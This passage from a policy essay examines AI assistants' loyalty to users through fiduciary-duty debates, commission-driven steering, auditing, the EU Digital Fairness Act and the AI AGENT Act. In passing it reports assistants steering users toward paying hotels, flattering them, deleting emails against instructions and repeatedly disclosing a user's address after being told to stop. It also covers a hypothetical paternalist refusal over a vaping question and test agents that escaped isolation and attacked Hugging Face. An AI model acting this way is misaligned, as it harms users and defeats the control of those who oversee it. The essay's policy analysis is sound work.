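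In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) treats loyalty as a matter of design as well as law. Erickson says fiduciary duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI, which Marks would dispute, but many of the measures in the paper don't require a statute or a court ruling. For example, an assistant could state a conflict of interest at the top of its message. If its provider had taken money from payday lenders, it would say so when a user asked about business loans. If the conflict threatened the user's wellbeing seriously enough, it could decline to advise and explain why.

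Companies might choose to put users first voluntarily. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* suggests that accepting a fiduciary role could attract customers who want an assistant they can trust. Erickson expects honesty to build trust over time but concedes that it may reduce engagement at first. But users can't reward loyalty they can't observe, and the sycophancy experiments suggest that many people prefer a flattering assistant. Voluntary loyalty will probably appeal most to companies that have little to gain from disloyalty.

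### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

The best-known critique of Balkin's theory is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen. In a 2019 post on Balkin's blog, Balkinization, Pozen called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair".

In *Symposium*, a summary of their argument, Khan and Pozen use Facebook as their example. The company's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for profits. Advertisers pay Facebook, so it has little reason to put users first. A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook doesn't need to track people across the internet to connect them with their friends. Surveys suggested that over two-thirds of users didn't know the company collected data to classify their interests, so they could hardly have given informed consent.

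Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, answers that the critics confused companies with their directors. The duties Balkin proposes would bind the company, whereas the corporate law of Delaware, where the big technology companies incorporate, binds the directors. Directors must pursue profit, but only within the law, so if a statute required Facebook to be loyal to its users, they would have to make it comply, just as they must make it pay its taxes.

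Courts also give directors wide freedom to judge what will benefit shareholders in the long run. According to Tuch, a 1919 Michigan case against Henry Ford's company is believed to be the only one outside corporate takeovers in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximise shareholder value. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already act as fiduciaries for their customers, while their directors owe duties to shareholders.

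Tuch seems right that a company can legally owe loyalty to its users and still have shareholders to satisfy. But a legal duty doesn't make the company want to comply. Tuch accepts that a strict duty might force major changes and cut off some sources of income, and thinks such changes could be desirable.

On Lange's account, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the activity if that also fails. For the Boston booking, the provider could refuse commissions altogether, or keep them but hide them from the model and from the staff who train it and rank hotels. If the assistant still favoured the hotels that paid, the provider would have to stop taking commissions or stop booking hotels.

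A commission is fairly easy to separate from the advice because it comes from a contract with a hotel. Lange thinks the pressure to keep people talking is much harder to remove, since the company may also train its model to increase a measure of engagement.

Khan and Pozen's points about Facebook apply less well to an assistant that people pay for. Someone who pays $20 a month for Dots is a customer, and an assistant needs some personal data to do its job. But a free assistant funded by commissions is in much the same position as Facebook.

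Their fear that a fiduciary duty would distract from stronger reforms also still applies. The duty wouldn't help users switch providers, make Amazon admit rival assistants, or fund agent advocates that serve only their users. Strict duties might even favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, ask whether the full duty should apply to every company that collects data or only to the most powerful, and note that lighter duties of loyalty are possible.

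Some supporters of the duty don't see it as a substitute for other reforms. The opinion article in The Capitol Forum calls it a necessary starting point that is probably insufficient without competition enforcement and privacy law. None of the replies to Khan and Pozen settles the political question of whether legislators would still be willing to pursue those reforms after passing a loyalty law.

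### Who decides what is best for the user

If a user asks which vape is best, an assistant that must serve his best interests might refuse to answer because vaping is bad for him. Erickson, who discusses this case, thinks the assistant should answer as a trusted adviser would, perhaps with a warning about the risks, and should refuse only egregious requests. Relevant factors include how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or gradual, and whether it affects anyone else. Erickson doesn't offer a rule for weighing them, and adds that people's idea of their best interests varies between cultures.

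*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) comes closer to treating loyalty as serving the user's own goals, except where that would break the law. On this view, a developer that imposes its own idea of harmlessness on the user may be disloyal. The two approaches could require opposite answers to the same request, so if a statute said only "best interests", companies would not know which approach to follow.

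Much of this difficulty disappears if the duty mainly forbids self-dealing. The provider then only has to keep its own gain from influencing the choice, and doesn't have to work out what is best for the woman in Boston. If she says she wants the $230 hotel because it has a bath, a loyal assistant books it. The Capitol Forum's article gives a similarly workable standard for flights, finding the cheapest one that meets the traveller's criteria.

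But a duty this narrow does little about emotional dependence or gradually worsening delusions, where the user may want what is harming her. Lange would use the duty of care for these. Developers would have to monitor patterns across many users, since one person reading her own chats may not notice a change that takes months. Lange acknowledges that this closer observation gives developers more power over users.

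As a check, Lange proposes outside reviewers who have no commercial ties to the company and are free to publish their findings. A developer that changes an assistant mainly because it thinks the change is good for people would need a stronger justification and, where possible, would have to offer an alternative setting. These safeguards are reasonable, but a company would still be monitoring intimate conversations and deciding when someone's attachment had become unhealthy. The paternalism objection therefore remains serious for companions and health advice, though it is weak for bookings and purchases.

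### When the user's gain is someone else's loss

Suppose a man asks his assistant to book tables at five restaurants for Saturday night and cancel four an hour before dinner. He gets more choice, but the restaurants lose money and other people can't get a table. This may well be legal, so an exception to the duty for illegal acts doesn't necessarily prevent it.

The Stanford proposal doesn't oblige a provider to carry out every lawful request, because its four obligations concern disclosure, self-interest, data and consent. A provider could refuse to make multiple bookings for any user and say so in advance. A broader duty to maximise the user's interests would make such a refusal riskier. Human professionals have explicit limits for this reason. For example, a lawyer may not lie to a court to help a client. A statute on assistants would also need limits to protect people who aren't users.

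A harder conflict arises when both sides use the same company's assistant. If the buyer of Matt Robb's keyboard had also used Muse, Meta would have owed loyalty to both men while they haggled over the price. According to The Capitol Forum's article, an estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller, because one wants the lowest price and the other the highest.

Large banks often owe duties to clients with competing interests, and try to manage this by stopping information from passing between departments. Meta could similarly keep Robb's minimum price from the buyer's assistant. But Meta would still control how both assistants bargain, and every extra dollar for one user would cost the other a dollar.

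A provider in that position could promise at most confidentiality and equal effort. Even that promise would be doubtful if the provider sold one side a stronger model, given how much better the stronger model did in Anthropic's trading experiment. Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work, and the Stanford proposal doesn't resolve them either.

### How a breach would come to light

Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't, according to The Capitol Forum. Sparky may steer people into buying more, or people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it. The figure alone can't show whether any shopper got disloyal advice.

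Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that lawsuits by users won't be enough, because the steering is designed to be invisible and each loss is usually small. They want companies to report incidents to the FTC when an assistant acts without authority, causes financial damage or seriously departs from its instructions. That should work reasonably well for accidents such as deleted emails, but a company that profits from steering has a reason not to report it.

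The duty is easier to enforce because a breach doesn't require harm. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that the $180 hotel was better, only that the provider had an undisclosed commission that could influence the choice, and it can use contracts and payment records to do so. Lange also wants companies to record their reasons for design decisions that affect users, and to separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who make such decisions.

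Testing can find steering that no document mentions. *Loyal Agent Evals*, from the Stanford project Loyal Agents, sets out 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business scenarios for checking whether an assistant acts loyally. Fixed rules and a language model score the assistant's observable conduct. An auditor with access to the provider's systems could also compare the assistant's choices with and without a commission.

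Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 hotel requests while the commission applies and another 1,000 after removing it. If the assistant picks the partner hotel 50% of the time in the first test and 35% in the second, the commission almost certainly caused the difference, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points. A three-point gap could easily be chance, and the auditor would need roughly 4,000 requests per test to detect it reliably. Yet across 10 million bookings a year, a three-point gap would put 300,000 people in the wrong hotel, and if each lost $150, the total loss would be $45 million.

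Even a clear result may not identify who is responsible. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that an assistant's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the one that built the app, the suppliers of tools and data, and the user, so no single party fits the legal role of agent. Lange answers that the duty should fall on whoever has control, and that companies which share control should share the duty. This works when a deployer has written "prefer our partner hotels" into the assistant's instructions, but less well when the preference comes from training and neither the deployer nor the company that trained the model intended it.

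*AI Agents are not ready* also argues that assistants can't fulfil fiduciary duties, because loyalty requires a kind of judgement and self-interest that software lacks. Placing the duty on companies answers the point about self-interest, but a company may still be unable to guarantee what its model will do. The Capitol Forum replies that if companies can't ensure that their assistants act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy them. This argument is persuasive for an assistant that manages someone's pension, but it sets too strict a standard for one that books hotels, since no employer can guarantee a human travel agent's loyalty either. A fairer standard would require the provider to remove the incentives it controls, test for remaining bias, and refund users when it finds any.

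## New laws proposed in the European Union and the United States

The European Commission and an American senator both proposed rules for AI assistants in 2026. The Commission's Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would be a broad consumer law with two articles on software that makes contracts for people. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act deals almost entirely with assistants. It would stop them from profiting at their users' expense and require the biggest platforms to give them access. Neither proposal is law yet, and both could still change a great deal.

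### Assistants in the Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which bans misleading and aggressive selling. Each country implements a directive through its own laws, but the new act would be a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 countries.

Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* describes the rules on assistants in Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act. The rules cover software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effect without human intervention. This definition doesn't depend on how the AI Act defines AI, so it may also include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. The rules apply to an assistant even if its user approves every purchase.

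On first using such an assistant, a consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

- approve every contract;
- approve only some contracts, using criteria such as a maximum price;
- approve none, and let the assistant make contracts alone.

The provider would have to confirm the choice in a form the user can keep, and the user could change it at any time. Before asking for approval, the assistant would have to show the basic terms, including the price and the seller's identity.

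This is better than an "Allow Always" button that appears halfway through a task. But people would make the choice when they knew least about the assistant, and those who chose to approve every action would soon tire of the prompts. The middle setting is the most useful if people set sensible criteria.

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, calls these articles the most innovative part of the proposal. They include a duty to give information, meant to stop assistants from becoming "double agents" that seem to work for the buyer but also serve a seller. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments by four researchers, Busch adds that the proposal fills a gap, because neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, regulates shopping assistants. His approval isn't surprising, since the Commission's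 impact assessment cites his research on AI agents.

The two articles concern contracts, so some other part of the law would have to cover an assistant that only gives advice, or one that deletes its user's emails.

### Manipulative design

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban companies from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act has a similar ban that covers only online platforms, while the new one would apply to any business that deals with consumers through a website or app.

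An annex lists ten "dark patterns", or manipulative design tricks, that would be illegal in all circumstances. They include creating a false sense of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights welcomes the list of banned tricks. Existing law already forbade many of them, but regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the tricks spread anyway. With a list, regulators would only have to show that a company used a trick on it.

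For assistants, the general ban probably matters more than the list. The listed tricks mostly involve buttons and notifications, whereas the models in the bookshop experiment steered people through their wording. A chat app is an online interface, so secretly instructing a model to promote certain books could well break Article 10. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, Article 10 as written doesn't require significant harm.

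Article 29 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would forbid companies from undermining the new digital rules through design or other conduct, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). For example, a provider couldn't make an AI agent's "approve every contract" setting so annoying that people stop using it. The four legal scholars support many of the proposal's ideas but leave open whether it protects people well enough from AI agents and personalised prices.

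### Addictive features and personalised prices

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, certain interactions with AI and rewards for daily use. Companies would mostly only have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

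Domínguez de Olazábal finds that reasoning hard to accept. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in to such features. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because these respondents chose to take part and already favoured regulation. Domínguez de Olazábal's practical objection is stronger. Companies made cookie consent difficult to get through, and people's frustration then became an argument against privacy law. Confusing off switches could have the same effect. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, also warns that one of the proposal's rules could become the new cookie banner.

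If only one user in ten changes the setting, an off switch protects 10% of users, while having the feature off by default protects 90%. An off switch may do even less about flattery, since many people in the sycophancy experiments preferred the flattering assistant. It is also unclear what the switch would turn off, because a provider can easily disable unprompted messages, but a model's warmth isn't a separate feature.

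Article 13 would ban companies from using profiling to set prices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm, if they know with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. A shop could still charge an adult who is not vulnerable more after learning her spending limit. EU law already requires sellers to disclose that they have personalised a price automatically, but not how much they have added.

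Companies wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable. This is sensible for privacy, but it benefits companies that avoid finding out. A seller would find it harder to claim ignorance if its own assistant had read a customer's messages about gambling debts.

Commentators also disagree about who should count as vulnerable. The proposal's test refers to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal criticises the test, pointing out that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The test might cover a person facing cancer treatment but not a lonely person who talks to a companion app every night.

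### Enforcement and timetable

National authorities currently enforce the law on unfair commercial practices. Under the proposal, the Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, these powers are the main reason for replacing the directive, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. One investigation could then cover an assistant that steers customers across Europe. A breach of the new digital duties would automatically count as an unfair practice.

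The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must now agree on a text, and either may demand changes. The act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. According to the blog, this is short for a law that requires companies to redesign so many interfaces. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which the whole act would apply to companies by 2030 at the latest. By comparison, Meta announced Muse in the EU three months after launching it in the United States.

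The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more a year. Neither figure shows how much harm AI assistants cause.

Some campaigners wanted a more ambitious law. In May, the DSA Observatory (2026) asked for the general rules to state explicitly that exploiting people's digital vulnerability is unlawful. After the proposal came out, critics quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) said the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros". This criticism is unfair given the blacklist and the fines, but partly justified on addictive features, where the Commission gave weight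 to the companies' business models. Busch and colleagues also note in their introduction that existing laws such as the Digital Services Act would take precedence where they overlap with the new one, probably to avoid complaints about overregulation.

### The AI AGENT Act

Warner released the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The same day, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Warner cited the attack as a reason for legislation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm.

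The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, so someone will almost certainly have to introduce it again.

The June text, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. If a woman wanted an independent assistant to shop for her on Amazon, the process would run roughly as follows.

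1. The assistant's provider registers with the FTC.
2. She authorises the assistant. The permission has to be documented, limited in scope and revocable.
3. Amazon gives the assistant access on the same terms as a human customer, through an interface built for assistants.
4. Amazon may set security standards and charge for heavy use, in proportion to its costs and risks. If it turns the assistant away on security grounds, it has to explain why to the provider and the FTC. The draft gives the provider 14 days to fix the problem, and it can appeal to the FTC.
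5. If she withdraws her permission, Amazon may block the assistant.

The rules would also cover social media, personal finance and AI services. A chatbot with more than 50 million American users would therefore count as a large platform, and its provider would have to let other companies' assistants operate users' accounts.

The bill calls an assistant of this kind a "custodial user agent". It would have to follow its user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It couldn't act in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It would have to keep records that the user can see, and it couldn't pass its authority to another company's assistant without specific permission. It couldn't use personal data for advertising, profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose.

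Users couldn't waive these protections. That goes further than the Stanford proposal for a duty of loyalty, which would allow other uses of data with informed consent. A ban on waivers would spare people another consent screen, but it would also prevent them from knowingly trading data for a free assistant.

The wording is weak because it places the duties on a "software-based agent", and software can't pay a fine. The provider would have to take reasonable measures to make its assistants comply, but an assistant's violations would count against the provider only if they formed a "pattern or practice". One serious mistake might therefore bring no penalty if the provider's precautions were reasonable.

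Unlike the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, this act would let the FTC seek a fine for a first breach. Each affected user would count as a separate violation, so a fine of $100 per user would total $20 million if an assistant had steered 200,000 people. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft doesn't give them a right to sue.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft bill doesn't determine when an assistant's agreement binds its user, or who bears the loss if an authorised assistant makes an unauthorised purchase. The bill would set up a working group of government agencies to develop ways of preventing harm from assistants' fraud, misuse or mistakes. The group's task covers harm to businesses and the government, but not to consumers.

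### The gap between registration and technical standards

The draft would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for limited, revocable credentials, for checking an assistant's identity and registration, and for recording what it does. Genasci Smith and colleagues noted that the draft does not require registered providers to use these standards. The FTC could let providers register by simply declaring that they comply with its terms.

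A bank could confirm that a reputable company runs an assistant but still not know whether the customer authorised the assistant to close her account. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make registration conditional on full compliance with NIST's standard for delegation.

The FTC could close part of the gap itself by requiring NIST's standard in the rules it would have to issue to ensure that platforms can verify requests for access. But the draft gives both agencies 180 days, so the FTC might have to finish its rules before seeing the standard. If registration depended on the standard, no provider could register until NIST finished it, so Congress would also need to allow a transition period.

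### Incident reports, privacy law and other countries

The AI AGENT Act would make platforms report suspected breaches of their security standards to the FTC but would not require providers to report their own assistants' mistakes. Warner's package also includes the Secure AI Development Act, which would require security testing of advanced models before release and create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.

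Genasci Smith and colleagues want mandatory incident reports to the FTC, with shorter deadlines for more serious incidents. They distinguish this from other bills that would require reports about advanced models but focus on catastrophic threats. Those bills might not require any report when an assistant deletes somebody's emails against instructions, because that doesn't threaten national security. If reporting is voluntary, an honest company's assistant may look worse than a rival's simply because the rival doesn't report.

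Genasci Smith and colleagues also propose a comprehensive federal privacy law that would include data minimisation and cover how companies pass on data as well as how they collect it. Suppose an assistant takes a man's income records from his bank and sends them to a lender for a loan application. He wants the lender to have the records, but a law that covers only collection may do little to regulate what the lender or the assistant's provider does with them next.

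A narrower bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, was introduced in the U.S. Congress in March 2026. It concerns AI systems that simulate personal interaction, and it defines collecting data to include receiving or accessing it. A similar definition in a general privacy law would cover an assistant that reads a mailbox without copying its contents.

No US state seems to have enacted a law specifically about assistants that act for consumers. Singapore has gone further with a voluntary framework for agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an assistant's powers and access before deploying it, make specific people accountable, test and monitor it, and inform its users.

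### Two cases under the proposals

Matt Robb, whose assistant gave his home address to a stranger, lives in Canada, so neither proposal would have protected him. The table therefore covers the same incident as if it had happened to one seller in Dublin and another in Chicago. It also covers the traveller whose assistant books a $230 hotel that pays a commission instead of a better-reviewed one at $180.

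| Case and proposal | Would forbid | Would require | Would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address, Digital Fairness Act | A permission screen that is likely to deceive | A choice of which contracts need approval | Messages that aren't part of making a contract |
| Address, AI AGENT Act | Acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations | Reasonable protection of the address, and a record of what the assistant did | Compensation for the user |
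| Hotel, Digital Fairness Act | Deceptive or manipulative presentation | The price and seller before any approval, and information to expose a "double agent" | A dearer choice that the assistant presents honestly |
| Hotel, AI AGENT Act | Benefiting at the user's expense | Reasonable care, and a record of the booking | Commissions that don't disadvantage the user |

If the rule covers sales as well as purchases, the seller in Dublin might have avoided the whole episode by choosing to approve every contract, because the assistant would have had to ask before agreeing to a price. But a buyer can ask for the address before making an offer, and a reply to that question isn't a contract. The seller's best argument would then be that "Allow Always" was deceptive, because the screen didn't make clear that the permission covered a reply containing the address.

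The seller in Chicago would have a stronger case, since few people expect an assistant to give their address to a stranger without checking. The provider would reply that the seller tapped "Allow Always". That reply would fail if the assistant kept giving out the address after its user told it to stop, as Muse reportedly did. Repeated disclosures would also start to look like a pattern. If the assistant had disclosed the address only once, the FTC might have to show that the provider's precautions were unreasonable.

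In the hotel booking case, the AI AGENT Act's prohibition is stricter than a disclosure requirement. The woman pays more for a worse-reviewed hotel, and the provider earns a commission. A lawyer could argue that the commission benefits the provider, not the "custodial user agent", which is software. A court would probably reject that argument because accepting it would leave the ban with almost no effect, but Congress could rule it out by adding the word "provider". The Act would also bar the provider from using the hospital's name to target adverts, even with the woman's consent.

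The June text does not separately require the provider to disclose a commission. If the two hotels were equally good and cost the same, the provider could apparently favour the one that paid it without disclosing the payment. The Stanford proposal would require disclosure in this case.

By contrast, the European proposal's rule against "double agents" would probably make the provider tell the woman about the commission, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the booking. If she had let the assistant book anything under $250 without approval, the more expensive hotel would be within her limit. Even if she had to approve it, she wouldn't learn from the price and the hotel's name that a better room cost $180.

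### Effects on competition

The AI AGENT Act would do much more than the Digital Fairness Act to reduce big platforms' control. Amazon couldn't reject a registered assistant merely because another company made it, and a platform that connected its own assistant to its services would have to offer competitors an equivalent connection. A platform also couldn't redesign its interface to obstruct competitors' assistants. Warner's office (2026) says it wants people to be able to change assistants freely without losing access to platforms. However, an old assistant's memory wouldn't transfer to the new one under the bill, so some of the difficulty of switching would remain.

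The data rules might also help, because a provider that can't use what its assistant learns for advertising or other secondary purposes gains less from holding a lot of personal data. But Davis Wright Tremaine expects such rules to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. Meta could pay for a free assistant out of its other profits for years, while a small company might have to charge from the start.

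Registration could also favour large companies. Under the draft, independent bodies could certify providers, and a certified provider would be presumed to have complied with its duties. Certification would be optional, but banks and platforms might come to expect it. If it cost $500,000 a year, a provider with 10 million users would pay 5 cents per user, while one with 20,000 users would pay $25, more than a month's subscription to Muse or Dots. The FTC or a certifier would have up to 180 days to evaluate a registration, and a start-up could run out of money while waiting for access.

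Even people who run an assistant only for themselves would count as providers and have to register. That could be a nuisance for anyone running open-source software such as OpenClaw or the independent assistants that Kapoor and colleagues hope to see. A short, free registration for individuals would solve most of the problem without exempting companies that handle other people's accounts.

The bill may also not cover assistants that don't use the special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address software that controls a user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user. Perplexity's Comet works in much this way, so the bill might not settle the company's dispute with Amazon. If Congress made the interface the only lawful way for assistants to access a platform, platforms could gain more control over assistants than they have under the Ninth Circuit's ruling.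 Providers that a platform had refused would then depend heavily on how quickly the FTC decided their appeals.

The Digital Fairness Act gives assistants no right to access a platform, so a European shop could still block them. The act would help a small provider that sells in several countries, because it could follow one set of rules instead of 27 national versions. But the duties apply to companies of every size, and authorities consider size only when they set the penalty. The three approval settings should be cheap to build. Checking whether a model manipulates people in ordinary conversation would cost far more, and a small company that rents its model from a larger one can't retrain it if the check finds manipulation.
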